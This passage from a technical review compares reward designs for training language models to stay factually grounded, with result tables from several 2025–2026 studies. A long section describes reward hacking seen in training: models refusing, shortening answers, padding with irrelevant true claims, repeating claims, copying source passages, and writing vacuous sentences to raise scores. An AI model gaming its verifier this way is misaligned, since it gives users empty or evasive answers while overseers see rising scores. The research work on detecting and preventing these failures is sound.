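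*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies a similar reward to each sentence of a small model's reasoning. A verifier checks the sentence against the supplied text, and training assigns the resulting reward to that sentence's tokens. Because the model can earn this reward with correct sentences that add nothing, the method also penalises supported sentences that are too similar to earlier ones.

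At least one widely available general model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, was also trained with a grounding reward. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) says that its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained a judge model to detect sentences that state a fact without supporting evidence in the context, and used the judge's verdicts as a reward. Moonshot based the idea on FACTS Grounding, a test of whether answers stay within a supplied document. The reward applies to sentences instead of extracted claims, and the report's description of it doesn't mention missing content, so it is closer to claim precision than to claim F1.

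Moonshot tested Kimi K2 on FACTS Grounding and two other hallucination tests. Those scores don't isolate the judge's effect, because the same stage of training also rewarded mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety. The Baichuan-M3 team measured the effect of its factual penalty separately, but that penalty doesn't check claims against a document the user supplies.

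## Results on open questions, and rewards other than F1

Open questions come without a source, so the reward needs a substitute for the list of reference claims. Li and colleagues used a checklist of facts that the model could already state. In three other experiments, researchers used a judge's preference, a KL penalty or a rubric to keep answers informative. The results conflict on whether an answer should lose its whole reward for a single error.

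### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta tried to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In their tests, these models made more errors than ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 44.7% precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. The researchers suspect this is because reinforcement learning for reasoning models mostly rewards mathematics and code.

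They trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. First, the model wrote ten answers with reasoning to each of about 3,000 questions and learned to imitate the most precise one. Then it trained with GRPO on about 4,000 other questions, using this reward:

*R* = *S*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*W*

*S* and *T* are again the numbers of supported claims and all claims. *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original Llama model, and 0 otherwise. The original Llama model is also the judge during training. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

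The reward includes the judge's preference because of an early failure. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This response had high precision and plenty of detail but hardly answered the question.

The weights λ and μ determine how much each term affects the reward. At λ = 0.01, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.007 to the reward, which is less than one point of precision adds. At λ = 0.1, doubling adds about 0.07. At μ = 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much as ten points of precision.

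The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer over the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Reward terms | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
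| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision reward alone, unsupported claims fell by more than half and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The rise is surprising because Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that such a reward teaches a model to write short answers with little detail. The answers still got worse in GPT-4o's judgment, with a win rate of 43.5%. One likely reason is that *S*/(*T* + 1) rewards safe filler even when the reward has no separate term for detail.

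Adding the detail term at λ = 0.01 raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell further, to 36.9%. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues examined the answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant. The detail term probably didn't cause all of this, since at that weight it barely changes the reward. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs, because the paper reports only one result for each setting.

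Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%. Compared with the precision-only run, precision was 1.6 points lower and there was one fewer supported claim per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose this version, which has no detail term, as their main model. Adding the detail term back at λ = 0.01 produced about four more supported claims and kept the win rate just above half. At λ = 0.1, the model wrote far more supported claims, but its win rate fell below half again.

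### Where Meta's gains came from

The paper reports a 23% gain in supported claims for the main model. However, the starting figures for the six sets average 24.1, not the reported 23.5, which would make the gain about 20%. The gain also varies widely between sets. Average supported claims rose only from 36.8 to 37.2 on LongFact and from 30.7 to 30.8 on FAVA, a set of information-seeking questions. More than 40% of the total gain came from the hardest part of Factory, where supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 and precision from 22.2% to 54.8%.

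The Factory result is suspiciously good. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, produced only 10.9 supported claims per answer on the same questions, with a precision of 22.3%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own answers, without a search engine, is unlikely to have gained more knowledge of difficult subjects than DeepSeek-V3 has. It more likely learned to write about better-known topics related to the question, as in the answer about Leon Wildes. Factory was also the only set on which the trained model lost to the original in GPT-4o's comparisons, with a win rate of 47.1%.

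On biographies, the gain looks more like better selection of claims. Precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, above DeepSeek-V3's 39.8%, but the trained model still made far fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3 (14.8 versus 24.0). One would expect this from a small model that has learned to leave out claims it would probably get wrong.

The imitation stage alone raised average precision to 55.9%, nearly half of the total gain, but cut supported claims to 17.5. Following it with DPO instead of GRPO gave 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model's, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues credit both online training and the fuller reward for the main model's higher win rate. The fuller reward seems to matter more. DPO used pairs chosen by precision, so the fairest comparison is with the precision-only GRPO run, which had a win rate of 43.5%. By that comparison, online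 training accounts for about 6 points of the 17-point gap and the relevance term for about 11.

The tests were partly independent of the training because they used the original VeriScore with different extraction and verification models, and GPT-4o instead of Llama as the judge. But both versions of VeriScore extract claims and check them against web searches in the same way, and no person checked the answers.

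### One contradiction fails the whole answer

Binary RAR gives an answer a reward of 1 unless the retrieved pages contradict it. It has no term for detail or relevance, so only the KL penalty discourages the policy from writing less. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with this reward on questions from real chatbot conversations. They compared it with DPO, a judge's rating of overall quality, and a graded reward based on VeriScore.

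The table shows the share of claims that were wrong on two sets of questions, and the AlpacaEval score for general chat quality. One of the sets, WildHallucinations, covers people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims, biographies | Wrong claims, WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
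| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Judge's quality rating | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Graded VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% "in long-form generation" reported in the paper's introduction is for biographies alone. The average across biographies and WildHallucinations fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, which is the 39.3% reduction in the abstract. Binary RAR beat the graded reward by 5.9 points on biographies but only 0.3 points on WildHallucinations. Its advantage was larger for Qwen3-4B, where the averages were 37.7% for binary RAR and 46.9% for the graded reward.

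The difference in chat quality is much clearer. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell by 0.8 points with Binary RAR and by 12.5 with the graded reward. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 1.3 points with Binary RAR and fell by 3.3 with the graded reward. The graded reward did better on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 87.2 to 88.7, while Binary RAR lowered it to 85.2.

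Binary RAR shortened biographies from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of wrong claims therefore fell by about three quarters. F1 would also reward this change. With a target of 30 facts, F1@K for these average counts would rise from 0.29 to 0.39.

The model also learned to say "I don't know" to short factual questions when the instructions allowed it. On PopQA, which asks about subjects of varying fame, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required an answer to every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Training had apparently preserved the model's knowledge and made it better at identifying questions it couldn't answer correctly. Binary RAR directly encourages declining to answer,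 because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the full reward.

### Was the comparison fair?

Chen, Asai and colleagues describe the graded reward in this experiment as the percentage of correct claims and mention no relevance term, so it differs from the reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues recommend. In Meta's experiments, rewarding precision alone also made answers worse, and adding relevance fixed this. The loss on AlpacaEval is therefore evidence against rewarding claim precision alone, but it provides little evidence about Meta's full reward.

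The stopping rule also complicates the comparison. Chen, Asai and colleagues planned to stop training if a model lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability. They used the same tests to report how much ability each model kept, so the rule may have made Binary RAR's losses look smaller. Training with the graded reward stopped after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, but the reported model had still lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score, which the rule should have prevented.

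Chen, Asai and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. This follows from the standard solution for training with a KL penalty, in which the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to:

*P*₀(text) × *e*^(*reward*/β)

*P*₀ is the starting model's probability. Every answer that passes gets the same factor, *e*^(1/β), so training doesn't change how likely a detailed correct answer is relative to a vague correct one. Under a graded claim score, the detailed answer can become relatively less likely, because a search may miss the evidence for some of its details, whereas vague statements are easy to confirm.

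However, even if this argument holds, training can still make answers shorter on average. Suppose the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, and 60% of the short ones pass but only 15% of the long ones. If training removes every failing answer, 80% of the remaining answers will be short, even though the relative probabilities of the passing answers haven't changed. The argument assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes and that training reaches the best policy.

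### Adding a rubric to the reward

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested an all-or-nothing reward with a stricter rule and found that it did reduce useful content. Their grounding score, *G*, is 1 if the judge finds support for every factual sentence in an answer and 0 otherwise. *C* is the answer's coverage of its rubric, and *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's. They trained Qwen3-4B with five rewards:

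- grounding only: *G*
- a version of Meta's reward: *G* + 0.1 log(1 + supported sentences) + 0.1*W*
- grounding and rubric: 0.5*G* + 0.5*C*
- grounding, rubric and relevance: 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*W*
- rubric only: *C*

Half of the 4,000 training prompts included a document, and half were open questions. The first three result columns below are averages over four tests similar to the training tasks: FACTS Grounding, LongFact, and biographies with and without a Wikipedia article in the prompt. The last two columns cover different kinds of tasks. CL-bench tests how well a model uses new material in its prompt, and the creative-writing score is the share of comparisons won against a fixed model.

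| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| Version of Meta's reward | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
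| Grounding, rubric, relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |

The grounding-only reward nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, from 0.214 to 0.412, but cut coverage from 0.459 to 0.334. The rubric-only reward raised coverage to 0.546, but fewer than one answer in ten was fully grounded. The weighted sums scored between these two rewards and beat the untrained model on both measures.

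One test, biographies without a supplied article, distorts the coverage figures. The untrained Qwen model's coverage averaged 0.39 on it, while every trained version scored below 0.05, including the one trained only for coverage. A 4-billion-parameter model is unlikely to recall that much about so many people, and the other untrained model in the study scored only about 0.05. The most likely explanation is that the team tested the untrained Qwen model differently, although they don't discuss this.

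The results differ when only the other three tests are averaged. The grounding-only reward then raises full grounding from 0.25 to 0.55 and lowers coverage only from 0.48 to 0.43. The version of Meta's reward raises grounding to 0.41 and coverage to 0.55. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that its general terms for detail and relevance add little coverage, but this conclusion depends on the doubtful test. The rewards that include a rubric still have higher coverage, at 0.63 and 0.65, though with less grounding.

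The loss of content is clearer on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document. With the grounding-only reward, the average answer shrank from 9.5 factual sentences to 4.6, and coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43.

Wang, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The grounding-only reward and the version of Meta's reward both raised full grounding from 0.21 to about 0.50, but they lowered coverage from 0.36 to 0.16 and 0.22. The paper's main results and its appendix disagree about which reward produced which result. In early runs with the grounding-only reward, answers became so short within a few training steps that the team added a penalty for very short ones.

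Adding the rubric barely reduced this model's grounding. The model trained with the equal sum of *G* and *C* scored 0.50 for grounding and 0.46 for coverage, so it was about as well grounded as the models trained with the two stricter rewards and covered more than the untrained model. The grounding term in this sum is still all-or-nothing, but Wang, Yang and colleagues call the sum "soft" because an answer with one unsupported sentence can still earn credit for coverage. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against rewarding only perfect grounding than against binary scores in general.

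### Tasks outside the training

On CL-bench and creative writing, the ranking of the rewards reversed. Training Qwen on grounding alone lowered its CL-bench score from 0.126 to 0.090 and nearly halved its creative-writing score. The rubric-only reward produced the best results on both. For Llama, the two stricter rewards cut the CL-bench score from 0.064 to between 0.017 and 0.025, while the sum with relevance raised it to 0.095.

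The CL-bench result is weaker evidence for rubrics than it looks, because CL-bench also scores answers with checklists. A model that has learned to cover as many likely checklist items as possible should do well on it.

Creative writing is a more independent test, and the relevance term seems to matter there. Adding grounding and rubric scores with equal weight lowered Qwen's score from 0.208 to 0.180 and the Llama model's from 0.046 to 0.028. Giving relevance a weight of 0.1 raised them to 0.292 and 0.058. In Meta's experiments, a small bonus for winning a comparison also kept the factual terms from lowering quality. But the final test in both studies was also a comparison by a language model, so some of the benefit may come from learning to produce text that such judges tend to pick.

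### Why the all-or-nothing rewards had different effects

Both studies used Qwen3-4B, so the choice of model can't explain why Binary RAR preserved quality and the grounding-only reward did not. The most important difference is probably what makes an answer fail. Binary RAR fails an answer only for a contradiction. For questions with a document, the judge used by Wang, Yang and colleagues fails an answer if any factual sentence lacks clear support. For open questions, that judge may also use general knowledge.

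A small difference in the failure rate per claim has a large effect on long answers. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 5% chance of lacking clear support and a 1% chance of contradicting the evidence, independently of its other claims.

| Claims in the answer | Chance of passing if every claim needs support | Chance of passing if only contradictions count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
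| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |

Cutting an answer from 40 claims to 5 makes it about six times as likely to pass under the strict rule, but only 1.4 times as likely under the lenient rule. Training with the lenient rule therefore pushes the policy much less toward short answers.

The two models also had different amounts of wrong content to remove. More than two thirds of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were wrong before training, so it could drop half of its claims and still keep nearly all the correct ones. On FACTS Grounding, about 44% of the untrained Qwen3-4B's answers were fully grounded, and its answers averaged 9.5 factual sentences. If errors were independent, about 92% of those sentences would have been supported. Cutting the average answer to 4.6 sentences must therefore have removed a lot of supported material.

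The studies also measure detail differently. Binary RAR shortened answers more by number of claims, removing 55% of the claims in biographies, while the grounding-only reward cut Qwen's factual sentences by 27% on average. Chen, Asai and colleagues counted the correct claims that remained but didn't check whether they were the important ones. Grading with a rubric does check this, so it might have revealed a loss that their count missed. Their stable AlpacaEval score suggests that any such loss was small for ordinary chat questions.

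The two teams also restrained training differently. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a KL penalty and stopped training early if the model's general ability fell. Wang, Yang and colleagues list no KL penalty among their settings, and their learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was three times as high. The KL penalty matters, because with a weaker one Qwen3-4B learned to write very short answers even under Binary RAR's lenient rule.

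None of these experiments isolates the cause. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried a binary version of VeriScore with a cutoff at half the claims, which is far more lenient than requiring support for all of them. To isolate the cause, an experiment would need to train the same model under each rule, with the same KL penalty and stopping point, and measure coverage with the same rubrics. Until someone runs it, the lenient rule looks safer for open questions, though not for clinical notes.

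### Both rewards on five models

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared Binary RAR with Meta's graded reward, including its detail and relevance terms. They trained three Qwen3 models and two Llama models with each reward, then tested them on five of the six question sets in Meta's study. They scored the answers by F1@K, using GPT-5 to extract and check the claims. The last column shows their own method, which doesn't use reinforcement learning.

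| Model | Before training | Graded reward | Binary RAR | Luo and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. Binary RAR is ahead on three models and behind on two, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer either. It also doesn't test whether Binary RAR preserves chat quality, which was its main advantage in the earlier study.

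Neither reward raised the models' precision much. Llama-3.1-8B's precision was 62.9% before training, 63.0% with the graded reward and 62.6% with Binary RAR. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reported a 23-point gain from the same starting model. On Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR raised precision by only 2.4 points, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had found a 24-point drop in wrong claims. Luo and colleagues used different training questions and a different evaluator, and they don't report the reward weights or the number of training steps. They may have trained their versions too little to reproduce the original effects.

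Recall did improve for the Llama models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 67.7% to 80.6% with the graded reward and 81.0% with Binary RAR. The rewards probably didn't cause most of this increase, because Binary RAR doesn't reward adding facts. Both runs may have benefited from an earlier stage in which the Llama models learned to reason before answering. The Qwen models could already do this, and their recall changed by no more than about three points.

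Luo and colleagues' own method, Calibration-Aware Generation, separates what a model considers from what it includes in its answer. Preparing the training data takes three steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and a program labels the step reliable if enough of them have support.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps, without adding new information.

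The model then learns by imitation to write the reasoning, the reliability labels and the revised answer. When it answers a new question, it labels its own reasoning and can leave out the parts marked unreliable. The smaller models also get further training from a larger model that has already learned the method. The table includes this stage for the models that used it.

For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised precision from 62.9% to 70.4% and recall from 67.7% to 79.0%. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2% to 69.7%, but recall fell from 79.4% to 76.8%. The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, which means that much of the dropped text must have been unsupported or contained nothing to check.

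The comparison somewhat favours this method because VeriScore both produced the method's training labels and scored the results. The advantage may still be real, since the labels apply to individual reasoning steps. Binary RAR and Meta's reward each give a whole answer one score, which doesn't indicate which claims raised or lowered it.

Luo and colleagues called a step reliable, and kept it, if a large enough share of its claims was supported. They tried cutoffs from 0.2 to 0.6, and F1 was highest at 0.4 to 0.5. This is close to the break-even point, which is half the current F1 and was between 0.27 and 0.40 for these models and tests. Stricter cutoffs made answers more precise but removed too many correct facts.

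## How models raise the score without better grounding

A score for supported text can rise because a model grounds its writing better or because it exploits something the formula doesn't measure. Pham and colleagues saw several such exploits in one experiment. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded it for the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. They also tried two common defences, a KL penalty and an additional penalty on the share of words copied from the passages. The table shows results on ASQA, where exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

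| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Supported share | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
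| DPO on the same score | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 words | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

Every form of training raised the reward and lowered exact match.

### Writing less or refusing

A model can raise the share of its sentences that are supported by deleting the unsupported ones. An answer with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score to 1, but the reader learns nothing more. A model can also stop writing any sentence that might be judged unsupported. When Qwen was trained without a KL penalty, its answers got shorter within the first quarter of training, and by the end 81% of them contained no sentence of the model's own.

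The KL penalty kept most of the length but led to more refusals. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for an explanation, refusals rose from 4.3% to 45.9%. A sentence such as "The passages do not contain the answer" can earn the full reward because the verifier often accepts it. Such a sentence also copies nothing, which probably explains why refusals rose so much further under the copy penalty. Across all of Pham's tests, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least in part, compared with about 15% for the untrained models.

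Some rewards deliberately give credit for refusing to answer. KnowRL, for example, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that their KnowRL runs collapsed into refusals when they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the initial imitation stage.

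### Padding with idle claims

A model can raise its precision by adding supported claims that don't help the reader, like the filler in the headache note. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded precision alone, the model's facts became less relevant. Amatya and colleagues found that even the fuller version of that reward rises with the number of irrelevant supported claims in a biography.

A reward for coverage alone encourages padding for a different reason. It doesn't penalize extra text, so a model can raise its score by adding any sentence that might satisfy a rubric item. *Eat Your Precision* reports this effect in Qwen2.5-7B after training it on medical questions to cover as much of each rubric as possible. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but answers became almost four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. In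 comparisons judged by GPT-5.4, the trained model's answers beat the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

The team added one rubric item forbidding padding and another forbidding errors, but the answers were still about three and a half times the original length, and the win rate was 4.3%. Two items among many probably carried too little weight to change the policy's behaviour.

Their own reward, FORK, includes a precision term that counts a sentence only if it is correct and necessary. To judge necessity, a grader first matches sentences to rubric items. Each item is worth one point, split equally among the sentences that address it, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total exceeds a threshold the grader sets for that answer. If five sentences address the same item, each gets a fifth of a point for it. The team used this method because the grader was unreliable when asked directly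 which sentences were necessary. Its direct judgments had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority judgment of three frontier models.

With FORK, coverage reached 32.5%, precision rose to 53.2%, and answers were 45% longer than before training instead of 278% longer. The win rate was 68.0%, compared with 65.4% for a much simpler reward based on a judge's overall preference between the new answer and the original model's. FORK's advantage was clearer in coverage, which reached only 27.5% under the preference reward.

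### Repetition

A verifier that judges claims one at a time accepts a supported claim no matter how often it is repeated. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, encountered this when they trained T5-large to explain its answers to yes-or-no questions and rewarded explanations that a larger model rated as factually correct. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice.

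Ramnath and colleagues then added a reward for varied wording, based on the share of two- to four-word sequences that were unique. The model stopped repeating itself but began writing incomplete explanations. For a question about whether someone on Venus was likely to suffer hypothermia, it defined hypothermia but never mentioned Venus. They give only examples, not rates, and their model was small and worked without a source document, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

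In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, write critiques of them and choose the better one. Part of the reward depended on how closely the critiques matched a human's. When the team measured the match by recall, the model wrote too many critiques. The training reward rose, but benchmark performance fell.

After a switch to F1 and longer training, the model learned to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for choosing correctly fell.

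A model can raise F1 by repeating a correct critique if the grader counts every copy. Suppose the human made two critiques and the model makes three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. If the model repeats the matching critique twice more, precision rises to 3/5, recall stays at 1/2 and F1 rises to 0.55. The team gave this part of the reward only when F1 exceeded 0.5, so the model would receive all of it instead of none.

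The explanation may be incomplete, because training also used a second model to predict the reward for examples without human critiques, and the policy may have exploited that model instead. As a remedy, the team instructed the grader to check for repeated arguments before computing the match, but they don't report whether it worked.

They had also tested the measures on 49 existing labelled critiques before training. A version of recall was the most accurate, agreeing with the labels 93.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the best version of F1. But recall proved easier to exploit in training.

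Core and Baichuan-M3 use a more direct remedy, which is to remove duplicates before counting. FORK's divided credit has a similar effect, since each extra copy of a point reduces the credit for the others.

### Copying the source

Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it belongs to a sequence of at least five words that also appears in the passages. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words are copied, and *authored* otherwise.

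The passages almost always support a sentence copied from them. In untrained Qwen3.5-9B's answers to ASQA questions, the verifier rejected 15.3% of the sentences the model wrote itself but only 4.2% of those it copied. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers, human annotators found errors in 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves and 1.9% of copied ones, so the difference isn't only a quirk of the verifier.

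Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, and let *s_c* and *s_a* be the shares of copied and authored sentences that the verifier accepts. The reward is then:

*R* = *s_a* + ρ(*s_c* − *s_a*)

With Qwen's acceptance rates of 95.8% and 84.7%, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the reward from 0.88 to 0.92, even if the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before. Even before training, answers that copied more had higher rewards than other answers to the same question, so simply picking the highest-reward answer out of eight increased copying.

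DPO also increased copying. Pham and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only pairs in which both answers copied about equally, but the share of copied words still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

Copied text is faithful to the passages, and in some uses the reader wants a quotation. But a reader who asks a question usually wants an answer that combines the relevant evidence, and exact match fell by 18 points when Qwen started copying. A high score for copied sentences also doesn't measure whether the model can ground sentences it writes itself.

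### Vacuous sentences

The verifier accepts a vacuous sentence even when given only the question, so a model can earn reward without using the passages. Trained with the same reward and no KL penalty, Llama-3.1-8B learned to write almost only vacuous sentences. Its answers shrank to about eight words, most often "A film was made" or "A song was released". The reward reached 99.8, while exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

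After this training, Llama copied only 4.6% of its words from the passages, compared with 72.8% for Qwen, although both models had the same reward. Someone monitoring only for copying would have missed Llama's failure.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues designed Authored-Sentence Credit to block both copying and vacuous sentences. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

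1. It is authored, not copied.
2. The verifier does not accept it when given only the question.
3. The verifier accepts it when given the passages.

A sentence that passes every test gets a credit of 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5, where *p* is the verifier's probability that the passages support it. The credit is 0 when *p* is 0.5, 0.26 when it is 0.6 and 0.85 when it is 0.9. A sentence that fails any test gets 0.

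Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it barely distinguishes copied sentences from grounded ones. Among the sentences in the untrained models' answers whose probability it would have changed, it would have raised the probability of 72% of the copied ones, 76% of the grounded ones and 59% of the vacuous ones. Authored-Sentence Credit instead gives each sentence its own advantage, which is its credit minus the average credit of all sentences in the group of answers, divided by the standard deviation of those credits.

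Suppose a group has two answers of three sentences each. The passages support all three sentences in answer A, but one is copied and another is vacuous. Answer B has two grounded sentences and one unsupported sentence.

| Sentence | Credit | Advantage by sentence | Advantage under GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: copied | 0 | −0.99 | +1 |
| A: vacuous | 0 | −0.99 | +1 |
| A: grounded | 0.9 | +1.24 | +1 |
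| B: grounded | 0.8 | +0.99 | −1 |
| B: grounded | 0.7 | +0.74 | −1 |
| B: unsupported | 0 | −0.99 | −1 |

GRPO reinforces all of answer A and discourages all of answer B, including its two grounded sentences. Authored-Sentence Credit reinforces the three grounded sentences and discourages the rest. A sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in the group, so training never reinforces it.

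### Results in 20 settings

Pham and colleagues trained four models on ASQA and RAGTruth questions and tested each on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. They compared their method with the supported-share reward plus a KL penalty, the copy penalty, and a reward for each supported sentence that omits the first two tests. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, judged the errors. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five sets.

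| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Vacuous sentences | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| Supported share with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Each supported sentence | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
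| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

The model trained with the copy penalty has the lowest error rate only because it refuses most questions. To detect such cases, Pham and colleagues flagged a result if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than 3 points, or if answers became more than 15% shorter. They flagged 55 of the 60 results for the other methods and none of the 20 for Authored-Sentence Credit.

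The error rate fell in all 20 settings, and the change was statistically significant in 14. Rewarding each supported sentence gave a slightly lower average error rate on the other three models, but those models copied more and wrote fewer supported sentences of their own.

Removing parts of the method from Qwen3.5-9B's training suggests that the copy test reduces copying and the vacuity test reduces vacuous sentences. Without the copy test, 33.3% of words were copied. Without the vacuity test, the share of vacuous sentences rose to 19.1%, and the error rate on one unfamiliar set of questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Using whole-answer advantages raised the error rate on four of the five sets.

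Human ratings support the gain in accuracy but suggest it is smaller than Gemma's verdicts indicate. Two annotators checked one authored sentence per answer for 250 ELI5 questions, without knowing whether the trained or untrained version of Llama-3.1-8B had written it. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's, a reduction of about a quarter. Gemma's verdicts on the same model and question set showed a 38% reduction.

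The evidence that readers would prefer the new answers is weaker. The annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 comparisons and the untrained model's in 12, and called the rest ties. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 12% of the time. Two judge models rated the new answers about equal to the untrained models', with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. The other methods did no better than the untrained models. The annotators preferred Authored-Sentence Credit to the supported-share reward with a KL penalty by 28 to 14.

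The copy test detects only matching sequences of words, so a policy could earn credit for close paraphrases. That didn't happen much here, since near-copies became less common in 17 of the 20 settings. The trained models also answered many questions that the passages didn't cover. When the untrained model had correctly refused such a question, the judge usually preferred the refusal. Pham and colleagues trained only models of up to 9 billion parameters, with a single run for each competing method.

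The method also has no test for relevance. "She came to the visit by bus" would pass all three tests in the headache example, because it isn't copied, a request for a note doesn't imply it, and the dialogue supports it. Authored-Sentence Credit removes vacuous padding but still credits specific, irrelevant facts.

### Wording the verifier favours

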